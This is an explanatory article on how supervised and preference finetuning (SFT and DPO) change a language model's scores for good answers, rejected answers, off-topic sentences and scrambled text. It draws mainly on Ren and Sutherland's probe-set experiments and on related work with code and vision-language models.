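# How preference-finetuned language models score irrelevant, ungrammatical and scrambled text

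## How a language model scores a text and how finetuning changes the score

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A chatbot writes by using the network to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, picking one, and repeating the process. The network can also compute how probable a finished response is given a prompt, no matter who wrote the response.

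Developers first pretrain these models on a very large body of text, then turn them into assistants by finetuning, a shorter training on smaller and more selective data. Finetuning usually starts with examples of good responses and continues with pairs of better and worse ones. This second part is called preference finetuning. Researchers can study what finetuning does by repeatedly measuring the probability of each text in a fixed collection during training. The collection can include good answers, fluent sentences unrelated to the prompt, and answers with their words in random order. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) is the main study of this kind.

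### From tokens to a score

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit rises to 3, the probabilities become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens lose more than half of their probability even though their logits haven't changed.

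The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageable, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of n tokens, and π is the probability under the model. The sum is the log-likelihood of the response, or its score for short. Scores are never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. A score closer to zero means a more probable text.

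Each term uses the token that appears in the text, even if the model gives it a low probability. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a paper on detecting plagiarism, scores existing documents this way, taking the logit of the observed token at each position and subtracting the logarithm of the softmax sum. The preceding tokens also come from the text, not from the model. This technique is called teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) traces it back to work from 1986 and 1989. The network receives the whole sequence at once, and a "causal mask" blocks each position from using later tokens, so a single pass gives the probabilities for every position. When generating text, by contrast, the model continues from its own earlier output, so a mistake in the third word changes what comes after it.

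The example below illustrates the consequences with made-up probabilities. The prompt is "What is the capital of France?", and each response has four tokens.

| Response | Probability of each token in turn | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It / is / Paris / . | 0.4, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | −1.6 |
| Cats / like / fish / . | 0.00002, 0.02, 0.05, 0.3 | −18.9 |
| is / Paris / It / . | 0.001, 0.05, 0.0005, 0.02 | −21.4 |

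The first score is the sum of −0.92, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.36. Most of the off-topic sentence's penalty comes from its first word. Once "Cats" is part of the context, "like fish" is a plausible continuation, and the mismatch with the question matters less. The scrambled response contains the same tokens as the correct answer, but it never becomes easy to predict, because each new token follows a context that already makes little sense. Two texts can therefore have similar scores for different reasons.

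Every extra token adds a negative number, or at best zero, so longer texts score lower. If each token had a probability of one half, a response of 4 tokens would score −2.8, one of 100 tokens −69 and one of 200 tokens −139. A score of −130, about where the preferred answers in Ren and Sutherland's experiments started, is normal for an ordinary answer, even though it corresponds to a probability with 56 zeros after the decimal point. Raw scores are useful for comparing texts of similar length, or the same text at two points in training, so Ren and Sutherland gave their random word sequences the same number of words as the answers they were compared with. The other remedy is to divide the score by the number of tokens, and Lambert notes that SimPO, a variant of preference finetuning, builds this averaging into training.

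### Supervised finetuning

Supervised finetuning (SFT) takes prompts with good responses and makes those responses more probable. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the score with the sign reversed:

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

The loss for the correct answer in the table is 1.6. Pretraining uses the same formula, but SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict what users type.

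At each position, the loss pushes the logit of the correct token up by 1 minus its current probability, and pushes every other logit down by that token's own probability. In the three-token vocabulary from before, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the pushes are −0.67, +0.76 and −0.09 if the second token is correct. They add up to zero, and most of the downward push falls on the most probable wrong token. A wrong token whose probability is already close to zero is hardly pushed down at all. A scrambled text consists largely of such tokens, so if its score falls a long way during SFT, direct pressure on its improbable tokens cannot be the main reason.

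Training changes the logits by changing the network's parameters, and the same parameters compute the logits for every prompt and context. A step that improves one answer therefore also changes the predictions for texts that were not part of the step.

### Direct preference optimization

SFT cannot mark one response as worse than another. Preference finetuning trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ that a human or another model has judged less good. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on such pairs and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that does not need the separate model. According to Lambert, DPO remains in wide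 use, although reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better.

The derivation starts from the goal of the older procedure, which is to maximize reward while staying close to a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference finetuning, usually the result of SFT, and a constant β sets the price of moving away from it. For any given reward, the best possible model under this goal multiplies each response's reference probability by e raised to the power of reward/β, and then rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around to express the reward through the model:

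reward(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

They combined it with a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the unknown term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from four scores:

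DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if the response is more probable than under the reference model and negative if it is less probable. The preference margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. As a pair's margin grows, the pair has less effect on the parameters.

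The loss depends only on the margin, and quite different changes to the two scores can give the same margin. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference scores are −100 for the chosen response and −105 for the rejected one.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −105 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −90 | −125 | +1 and −2 | 3 | 0.05 |
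| Both up | −60 | −95 | +4 and +1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Both down | −110 | −145 | −1 and −4 | 3 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable, but the loss is the same as in the other two rows.

The last row also describes what tends to happen. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 355 million parameters, on 100 preference pairs and recorded the average scores. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and the rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A normal training run makes far fewer passes, but the chosen responses had already fallen to −280.5 after a hundred. Researchers call this fall in the chosen responses' scores "likelihood displacement".

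Some of this decline is to be expected. Developers commonly obtain the reference model by running SFT on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble what the reference model itself would write. *From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up by Rafailov and three colleagues, points out that the log-ratio in the implicit reward, averaged over texts sampled from the reference model, is never positive, and is negative whenever the two models differ. This holds for any two probability distributions. To the extent that SFT has matched the chosen responses, DPO must therefore make them less probable on average. So a falling score during DPO does not by itself show that the model has learned to disfavor the text.

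### Off-policy and on-policy data

The outcome also depends on where the responses in the pairs come from. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. On-policy data are responses that this model produced itself, while off-policy data come from people or other models, usually in a fixed dataset collected beforehand. According to Lambert, only samples from the model's current state are on-policy in the strict sense, but many people who work on preference finetuning also use the term for samples from the checkpoint at which DPO began.

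Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe was on-policy in the looser sense, because people compared two responses sampled from the reference model. They expected practitioners to prefer reusing public datasets, and many do. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, took chosen responses from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected responses from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite approach, online DPO, as a loop of training on the current pairs, making the result the new reference model and generating fresh pairs.

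A text that the model has just produced starts with a fair probability, but Ren and Sutherland argue that off-policy responses, both chosen and rejected, are likely to start with a low one. DPO then lowers the probability of a rejected response that was already improbable. This is the condition for what they call the squeezing effect, in which probability shifts towards the model's most likely output and away from most others.

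### Why the scores of other texts move

Neither loss contains a term for texts outside the training data. Kim and colleagues prove that many different models can therefore minimize the DPO loss. If a model minimizes it, we can scale the probabilities of all responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability in any way over all other responses, whether better answers or gibberish, and the new model will also minimize the loss.

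The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so if SFT makes one response more probable, others must become less probable. Ren and Sutherland use this constraint to explain why SFT lowers the probability of every response except the training answer. If DPO makes both responses in a pair less probable, probability shifts to responses outside the data, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) observes.

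However, the requirement that probabilities sum to one explains less by itself than it seems to. In their SFT runs, the average score of the training answers rose from about −130 to about −90, which is a gain in probability of less than 10⁻³⁹. If all other responses lost probability in proportion to what they had, the change in each would be too small to measure.

The constraint has a stronger effect on single tokens. Suppose SFT raises the probability of "It" as the first word of the answer about France from 0.4 to 0.8. The combined probability of all other first words then falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If they shrink in proportion, each falls to a third of its earlier value, and every response that begins with one of them, including the scrambled "is Paris It .", loses 1.1 points of score on its first token. The second token of the scrambled response, "Paris", follows "is", which is not how the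 training answer begins. The probabilities in that context also sum to one, but separately, so the change to the first word affects them only through the parameters that compute both sets of probabilities.

When a scrambled text's score falls at one position after another, even though the model was never trained on that text, the cause must be largely how the network generalizes changes from one context to others. It is still unclear whether this reflects a learned preference for relevant, well-formed text or is only a by-product of making other texts more or less probable.

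## How the probe is built

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁶¹ different responses of 13 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Researchers who study how training on one response changes the scores of others can't track them all, so they pick a few texts that differ from the training text in known ways.

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, obtained such texts by having ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and 1,000 documents from C4, a large body of web text, changing only the topic, only the style or only the facts. For instance, an abstract about a rare tumor became a passage about financial fraud with the same structure, or a description of the same tumor in casual speech. They then finetuned GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million PubMed abstracts and tracked how much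 higher the original documents scored on average than the rewritten ones. If two sets of documents differ only in style, a growing gap means the model has shifted towards one of the styles. Topic and style accounted for most of the change, and new facts for only a small part.

These were all whole, fluent documents, scored without a prompt. Ren and Sutherland score every text as a response to a prompt, so a text can be off-topic, and they include texts that are not fluent at all.

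### The training runs and the measurements

Ren and Sutherland first draw 5,000 examples at random from a public preference dataset. They use two datasets in separate runs: Anthropic-HH, in which people picked the better of two responses by an AI assistant, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses from many models. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

They then pick 500 of the 5,000 examples for the probe set and collect further responses for each of the 500 prompts. With 14 kinds of response, the full set has about 7,000 texts. The 500 examples stay in the training data, so the model does train on their chosen responses, and during DPO on their rejected ones too. (A second probe set, which they built from test prompts, has no training text in it.)

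They score the probe set every 25 updates. Each update uses four examples, so they take a measurement every 100 examples, or 50 times per epoch (one pass through the training data). For each kind of response, they report the average score over the 500 prompts. The scores are raw sums over tokens, so long responses dominate the average. If a long response moves from −400 to −360 and a short one from −40 to −36, both have moved by a tenth, but the long one contributes ten times as much to the change in the average.

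The six models are small. Four belong to the Pythia series and have 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI pretrained all four on the same data in the same way, so they differ mainly in size. The other two are versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters, which were pretrained differently. The comparison of SFT across models leaves out the larger Qwen model. When Ren and Sutherland run DPO after SFT, they keep the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ in both stages, so a higher learning rate cannot explain any faster change in scores during DPO.

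In the DPO runs, they also record the likeliest-token score. They compute it by adding up the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The context at each position still comes from the chosen response, so these tokens need not form a sentence. For the answer "It is Paris.", they might be "Paris", "is", "the" and a full stop. The score therefore measures how concentrated the model's predictions are, and it is not the log-probability of any text the model would actually write.

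### The fourteen responses to one prompt

Ren and Sutherland print the complete set of responses for one prompt, an unfinished conversation about cigarette odor. A user asks how to get the smell out of a room. The assistant replies that there are products for this and asks what is going on, and the user answers, "What do you mean?" Each text in the table is a candidate for the assistant's next reply. Dots mark where a text continues.

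| Group | Response | Text in the example |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic | Initial response, by the model before finetuning | I'm not a chemist, but I'm guessing that most of the cigarette odor … |
| On-topic | Chosen response, from the dataset | You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened? |
| On-topic | Chosen, rephrased by the model itself | I believe there are products that will work at removing cigarette odor. |
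| On-topic | Chosen, rephrased by ChatGPT to keep the meaning | You brought up the issue of a cigarette odor, could you … |
| On-topic | Chosen, rephrased by ChatGPT to keep the format | Can you provide details on the odor you noticed earlier? |
| On-topic | Rejected response, from the dataset | If you tell me about your situation, I can try … |
| On-topic | Rejected, rephrased by the model itself | I'm not sure what you mean. I'm not sure what you're asking. |
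| On-topic | Rejected, rephrased by ChatGPT to keep the meaning | Should you share details of your circumstances with me, I … |
| On-topic | Rejected, rephrased by ChatGPT to keep the format | If you share your circumstances with me, I'll do my best … |
| Off-topic | Chosen response to another training prompt | Let's take a look at the next month's release schedule. … |
| Off-topic | Chosen response to a test prompt | You've searched through quite a few results and haven't come across a recipe … |
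| Off-topic | Random sentence by ChatGPT | The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with joyful abandon. |
| Scrambled | Shuffled chosen response | me about mentioned can smell, tell happened? You cigarette something you a what |
| Scrambled | Shuffled unrelated text | you a through few You've recipe yet. and across quite a searched … |

The chosen response is the reference point for all the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a PhD thesis that restates the design, gives two rough criteria for selecting the others: how well a response suits the prompt, and how closely its structure resembles that of the chosen response. Structural resemblance can be measured by edit distance, for example, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Both criteria reflect how people judge similarity, and a network may group texts differently.

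### On-topic responses

The initial response is what the model would have written before any finetuning, so a fall in its score indicates how far finetuning has moved the model. The chosen and rejected responses both answer the prompt, but SFT trains only on the chosen one.

The model does not train on the rephrasings, so any change in their scores must come from training on other texts. A rephrased chosen response and a rephrased rejected response are equally new to the model but resemble different training texts. If the score of one rises relative to the other, that is evidence that training on a response affects closely similar texts more than it affects other answers to the same prompt.

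Ren and Sutherland produce the rephrasings in three ways. In self-rephrasing, the model from before finetuning is given the prompt and the response, and writes its own answer using the response as a guide. This should produce a text with similar content in a style to which the model already assigns high probability. For the other two, they ask ChatGPT to rewrite the response, either in different words with the same meaning or in the same format with as different a meaning as possible. Comparing the results should show whether the effect of training spreads mainly to texts with the same meaning or to texts with the same form.

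The cigarette example shows how this can go wrong. The format-keeping version of the chosen response still asks about the smell, so its meaning has hardly changed, and it loses the two-part structure it should have kept. Following the instruction would have produced something like "You mentioned something about a football match, can you tell me who won?" The format-keeping version of the rejected response keeps the meaning as well as the format. When the model rephrased the chosen response, it repeated a sentence from the assistant's earlier turn almost word for word, and language models usually find text that repeats its context easy to predict. When it rephrased the rejected response, which offers more help, it wrote only that it was confused.

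One example cannot show how common such failures are. Zhang and Wu had people check ChatGPT's rewrites and found that about 95% of them followed the instructions. But the instruction they print was more specific, naming finance as the new topic and requiring the structure to stay strictly unchanged.

The instruction also conflicts with how Ren and Sutherland group the responses. They count the format-keeping versions as on-topic, but ChatGPT receives only the response, not the prompt. If it follows the instruction and changes the meaning as much as possible, the result will often no longer answer the prompt, like the sentence about the football match.

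On UltraFeedback, the ChatGPT versions are probably also shorter than the originals. The instructions specify "an output sentence", whereas many answers in that dataset run to several paragraphs. During SFT, the chosen responses there score between roughly −400 and −200, depending on the model and the point in training, while rephrasings that keep their meaning score between −170 and −130. If the rephrasings were as long as the originals, they would be unlikely to score so much higher, because the model trained only on the originals. On Anthropic-HH, where answers are shorter, the chosen responses and their rephrasings start at similar scores. The UltraFeedback results for rephrasings may therefore be results for short summaries of the answers.

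### Off-topic responses

All three off-topic responses are fluent, but none answers the prompt. One is the chosen response to another training prompt, so the model trains on it, but only as an answer to that other prompt. Another is the chosen response to a test prompt. It comes from the same dataset and is equally irrelevant, but the model never trains on it. Any difference between the scores of these two should therefore come from training, not from relevance or style.

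The random sentence also lacks the conversational manner that the training responses share. Ren points out that the test-set responses tend to read like replies to somebody, whereas ChatGPT's random sentences are mostly plain descriptions. The sentence about the purple cat is good English, but an assistant would not say it to a user. If its score behaves differently from that of a test-set response, the conversational manner of the training data could be the cause, but so could ChatGPT's own writing style.

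Ren and Sutherland pick the off-topic responses at random from those written for other prompts, so some may suit the new prompt by chance. In the cigarette example, the reply about upcoming games is clearly irrelevant, but a request for more information, such as "Can you tell me a bit more?", would have fitted well, as it would in many conversations. With 500 prompts, a few accidental matches will not change the average much, although they make the off-topic and on-topic groups less distinct.

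The random sentences should have as many words as the chosen responses. In the example, the random sentence has 12 words and the chosen response has 13. But on UltraFeedback, the random sentences score between −190 and −130 during SFT, about the same as on Anthropic-HH, even though UltraFeedback's chosen responses are much longer. ChatGPT therefore seems to have written sentences of ordinary length for both datasets.

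Differences in length therefore distort direct comparisons between kinds of response. In the cigarette example, the initial response has 48 words and the chosen one has 13. Tracking one kind of response over time avoids this problem, but the size of a change also depends on length. If every token becomes slightly less probable, a text with twice as many tokens loses about twice as many points.

### Scrambled responses

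The shuffled chosen response has exactly the same words as the chosen response in a different order, including the capital letter of "You" and the question mark attached to "happened". A model that had learned only which words go with a prompt would score the two alike, so a gap that widens during training has to do with word order. Comparing the shuffled chosen response with the shuffled unrelated text could show whether relevant words still raise the score when the order is random.

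It is less clear what the shuffled unrelated text is. In the main text, Ren and Sutherland call it a purely random sequence of words, with as many words as the chosen response. In an appendix caption, they write that they created a random sentence and then shuffled it, and Ren also describes it as a shuffled version of a generated sentence, like the one about the cat. The printed example fits neither account, because it contains the 16 words of the test-set response about recipes, while the chosen response has 13 words and the sentence about the cat has 12.

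The scores on UltraFeedback suggest that the example is typical. During SFT, the shuffled unrelated texts score between about −1,340 and −1,240. If they were shuffled versions of the random sentences, which score −190 to −130, shuffling would have made the scores about eight times as negative. On Anthropic-HH, the chosen responses start near −140 and their shuffled versions score between −420 and −370, which is about three times as negative. The test-set responses on UltraFeedback score between −480 and −380, and tripling those scores gives roughly the scores of the shuffled unrelated texts. Ren and Sutherland therefore probably shuffled real answers to other prompts. If so, the probe set has no texts made of words drawn independently at random, and both scrambled types have the vocabulary of ordinary replies.

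Matching the number of words does not match the number of tokens either. This hardly matters for the shuffled chosen response, because tokenizers split most words the same way wherever they appear, with a few exceptions, such as a word that moves to the beginning of the text and loses the space before it. The difference can matter more for the unrelated text, because a rare or long word often takes up several tokens. A text with many of these words would have more terms in its sum and so a lower score.

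A more serious limitation is that shuffling destroys grammar and meaning together. Nobody could work out from "me about mentioned can smell, tell happened?" what the assistant wants to know. A beginner in English might instead write "You mention something about cigarette smell, can you telling me what happen?", which has several mistakes but is easy to understand and answers the user as well as the chosen response does. The probe set contains no texts of this kind. Ren labels the scrambled group "ungrammatical", but a fall in its score could just as well come from the loss of meaning, so it cannot show how finetuning affects bad grammar on its own.

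The probe also lacks partly shuffled texts. Versions with one, two and then ten pairs of neighboring words swapped would show whether scores change gradually as a text becomes more disordered, or whether all texts outside normal English are scored alike.

The scrambled texts are also by far the least probable in the set from the start of training, so disorder and low probability always occur together. Separating the two effects would require fluent texts with about the same low probability per token, such as correct sentences made up of very rare words. If the scores of those texts fell as the scrambled texts' scores do, low probability would be enough to explain the fall, without appealing to word order.

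### Why the probe suits off-policy training

The comparisons depend on the training texts staying the same throughout the run, as they do in off-policy DPO. A rephrasing of the chosen response is as close to the training text at the end as at the start, so any change in its score must come from a change in the model.

In on-policy DPO, the training pairs keep changing, so the chosen response in the probe set may never occur in training. In that case, its rephrasings are no longer close variants of a training text. Ren and Sutherland mention this difficulty and leave probing on-policy methods to later work.

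One could still score the same off-topic and scrambled texts during on-policy training, but there would be no fixed training response to compare them with. One could instead make new rephrasings and shuffled versions from each batch of responses, but the average score could then change because the texts had changed, even if the model had not. To rule this out, one would have to score each set of texts with the model before and after it trained on that batch. That would measure the effect of each round of training, but it would not give one continuous curve for the whole run. Ren proposes the more modest extension of classifying the probe responses by how on-policy they are, as well as by their similarity to the chosen response. The existing set already contains three texts that the model wrote itself, the initial response and the two self-rephrasings, but it wrote them before finetuning,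 so they become less on-policy as training proceeds.

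## What happens to each kind of text during training

During SFT, the training answers become steadily more probable, most other fluent texts rise slightly in probability before falling, and scrambled texts fall from the start. During DPO, nearly every text in the probe set becomes less probable, including the chosen responses. Ren and Sutherland state only a few scores as numbers, so the other values given here for their runs are approximate readings from their plots.

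### Supervised finetuning

The scores of the chosen responses rise throughout the run, from about −130 to about −90 on Anthropic-HH. After about six epochs on UltraFeedback, they reach roughly −320 in the smallest Pythia model, −280 and −240 in the next two, and −180 in the largest.

The scores of the rejected responses rise slightly in the early updates and then decline. The scores of ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen response, the responses to test prompts and the random sentences do the same. Among the off-topic texts, only the training answers to other prompts have scores that keep rising, though more slowly than those of the chosen responses.

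The early gains are small. In one Anthropic-HH run, the average score stayed between −144 and −134 for the test-set responses over the first three epochs, and between −168 and −164 for the random sentences. A four-point gain makes a sentence about 55 times more probable but changes its score by only about 2%. The random sentences also tended to start falling earlier than the test-set responses. Ren explains that they found these turning points by smoothing the curves and computing when each one began to decline.

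The next table shows the range of average scores during SFT across the five models other than the larger Qwen. Each range includes differences between models as well as changes during training, so a single model's curve covers only part of it. Ren and Sutherland published no curves for the two self-rephrasings.

| Response | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Initial response | −150 to −120 | −400 to −300 |
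| Chosen | −140 to −70 | −400 to −180 |
| Chosen, rephrased to keep the meaning | −155 to −130 | −170 to −130 |
| Chosen, rephrased to keep the format | −135 to −110 | −160 to −120 |
| Rejected | −120 to −85 | −380 to −260 |
| Rejected, rephrased to keep the meaning | −135 to −110 | −200 to −150 |
| Rejected, rephrased to keep the format | −120 to −100 | −150 to −110 |
| Chosen response to a test prompt | −160 to −130 | −480 to −380 |
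| Random sentence | −190 to −150 | −190 to −130 |
| Shuffled chosen response | −420 to −370 | −1,300 to −1,200 |
| Shuffled unrelated text | −380 to −340 | −1,340 to −1,240 |

On Anthropic-HH, the rejected responses start with higher scores than the chosen ones, perhaps only because they are shorter, so how the scores change during training is more informative than the scores themselves.

Scores for both kinds of scrambled text fall from the first updates, but the fall is modest relative to how low the scores already are. On Anthropic-HH, scores for the shuffled chosen responses stay within a range of about 50 points across all five models, so no model can have lowered them by more than about 14%. On UltraFeedback, the limit is about 8%. By comparison, the score for the chosen responses on Anthropic-HH rises by 40 points from −130.

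Later in SFT, the scores of the rejected responses, the rephrasings and the random sentences fall too. The scrambled texts start much lower and, unlike the others, don't rise early in training. A comparison of only the middle and end of the run would show SFT lowering the scores of good paraphrases, irrelevant sentences and scrambled words.

The initial response also becomes less probable, and its rate of decline serves as a baseline. Rephrasings of the chosen response lose probability more slowly than this, while rephrasings of the rejected response lose it at about the baseline rate. When Ren and Sutherland instead trained the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on the rejected responses, rephrasings of the chosen response declined at the baseline rate and rephrasings of the rejected response declined slightly more slowly. Texts that resemble the training answer therefore lose probability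 more slowly, even when people judged that answer to be worse.

### Direct preference optimization

During DPO, the margin between the chosen and the rejected response keeps growing while both scores fall. Ren and Sutherland write in their main text that none of the responses they track increases in score during DPO. In their appendix, they report more precisely that the chosen response's score first rises and then falls. The rise is brief, and the later decline is always slower than the rejected response's.

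The UltraFeedback runs show the difference most clearly. Over eight epochs, the scores of the chosen responses stay within a range 20 to 50 points wide, depending on the model, while those of the rejected responses fall by about 100 to 175 points. In the largest Pythia model, the chosen responses' scores move between −325 and −350 and the rejected responses' scores drop from about −320 to about −460, so nearly all of the growth in the margin comes from the rejected responses becoming less probable.

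Of the responses and their rephrasings, the rejected response's score falls fastest, followed by the scores of its rephrasings, then those of both kinds of chosen rephrasing, and finally that of the chosen response. On Anthropic-HH, for example, the rejected responses drop from about −120 to about −240 in eight epochs. The chosen responses start near −140 and stay above their rephrasings, the lowest of which reach about −220.

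On UltraFeedback, the rephrasings lose more points than the chosen response despite being much shorter, which strengthens that finding. The comparison with the rejected response is less certain. In the largest Pythia model, the rejected responses lose about 140 points, or 44% of their starting score. Their rephrasings have scores from −140 to −260, so they lose fewer points but probably a similar share. The claim that the rejected response falls faster than its rephrasings is better supported on Anthropic-HH, where the texts start with similar scores.

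The scores of off-topic and scrambled texts fall much faster during DPO than during SFT, although Ren and Sutherland used the same learning rate for both. On Anthropic-HH, the off-topic texts in the table never score below about −190 during SFT. Their lowest scores during DPO are about −350 when it follows ten epochs of SFT and about −280 without SFT. Scrambled texts stay above about −420 during SFT but fall as low as −600 after roughly eight epochs of DPO. The score of the most likely token rises at the same time.

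DPO can lower the scores of rejected responses proportionally more than those of scrambled text. In the small Qwen model, both lose about 200 points, which is a large drop. The rejected responses fall from −100 to −300, so their scores become three times as negative, while the scores of the scrambled texts become about 50% more negative.

The following table summarizes the directions of change.

| Response | During SFT | During DPO |
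|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Rises throughout | Rises briefly, then falls slowly |
| Chosen, rephrased by ChatGPT | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than the chosen response |
| Rejected | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls fastest of the on-topic responses |
| Rejected, rephrased by ChatGPT | Falls about as fast as the initial response | Falls faster than the chosen rephrasings |
| Initial response | Falls | No published curve |
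| Training answer to another prompt | Rises slowly | Falls |
| Test-set response or random sentence | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls much faster than in SFT |
| Scrambled text | Falls from the first updates | Falls much faster than in SFT |

### How consistent the results are across models

For any given kind of text, scores move in the same direction during SFT in all five models and on both datasets. Ren and Sutherland report small differences between the Pythia and Qwen series, such as in the curves for the random sentences. For DPO, they compare three Pythia models and the smaller Qwen model, and the chosen responses, rejected responses and rephrasings fall in the same order in all four.

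The speed of the changes varies between models much more than the order of the curves does. In six epochs of DPO on Anthropic-HH, the scores of the rejected responses fall by about 60 points in the smallest Pythia model and by about 200 in the Qwen model, which is only slightly larger. The order is therefore a better guide to how another model would behave than the size of any one change.

There is less evidence on how DPO affects texts that do not answer the prompt. The comparison across models covers only the chosen and rejected responses and their rephrasings. Ren and Sutherland plot the off-topic texts separately during DPO only for Anthropic-HH. They report somewhat more evidence on scrambled texts, whose scores also fall in runs with the larger Qwen model on both datasets.

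None of these models is large. *InfoPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO meant to keep the chosen responses from losing probability, also runs ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B for comparison. In that run, the log-likelihood values for the rejected responses fall steadily, the gap widens, and the values for the chosen responses drop below zero and keep falling. A log-likelihood is never above zero, so these values must be relative to some baseline, most likely the reference model. The pattern matches the smaller models, and Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run also showed both responses becoming less likely. Neither run includes off-topic or scrambled texts, so they confirm only the result for training pairs.

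### The same design applied to computer code

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, repeated the experiment with programs instead of conversational answers. They drew 2,500 training examples from preference data based on APPS, a collection of programming problems, and used 500 of them as a probe set. They finetuned three code models (DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion) and scored the probe set every 100 updates.

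The probe responses were chosen to suit two kinds of preference. In one task, the chosen program is correct and the rejected one is not, and the probe set adds programs similar to each. In the other, the chosen program is more efficient than the rejected one. The probe set for this task adds one program that is more efficient than the chosen one and one that is less efficient, because the best program in a dataset is often not the best possible.

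The results for programs largely agree with those for conversation. SFT raises the score of the chosen program throughout. DPO lowers the scores of all the tracked programs, and in the correctness task the scores of the rejected program and its variants fall most. The chosen program also becomes less probable when DPO follows SFT.

One difference is that Yin and colleagues mention no early rise during SFT for the other programs, which they describe as becoming less probable while the chosen program gains. Code and conversation may really differ here, but Yin and colleagues also measured less often. If they used batches of four examples, as Ren and Sutherland did, they took about six measurements per epoch instead of 50 and could have missed a brief rise.

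Yin and colleagues also ask whether a fall in the chosen response's score is harmful. In their example, the reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The first is the chosen response and the second is the rejected one. A model that changes these probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, although the chosen response has lost a third of its probability. The model has become worse if the chosen response was the correct program and the third has a bug, but it has improved if the third program is correct and faster.

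They therefore expected SFT alone to be enough for correctness, where tests can show that the chosen program is right, and SFT followed by DPO to work better for efficiency. They also combined the two losses in Adaptive Preference Optimization, which relies mostly on SFT while the model gives the response a low average probability per token and shifts towards DPO as that probability grows. This method raised the chosen program's probability in both tasks. In the efficiency task, it also gave the program that was better than the chosen one a higher final score than SFT alone did.

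The study provides no direct evidence about nonsense, because every program in the probe set is an attempt at the given problem. The set contains no working solutions to other problems and no programs made of shuffled tokens. Code would suit such a test because a compiler can check whether a program is well formed, and running it shows whether it solves the problem. Researchers could therefore vary form and relevance separately, which is hard to do with conversational English.

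### Vision-language models

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, applied the approach to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that writes text about images. The model has 72 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest model in the original study. The prompts contain photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, and the responses are captions. To create preference pairs, they had GPT-4o make good captions worse through small changes.

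Another study also used a fixed probe set, with 1,000 COCO examples, but measured how the model's predictions changed as a whole rather than how it scored different kinds of text. One of its measures was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Entropy dropped sharply during ordinary SFT on about 85,000 examples, but stayed higher when training included a penalty designed to limit the model's overconfidence.

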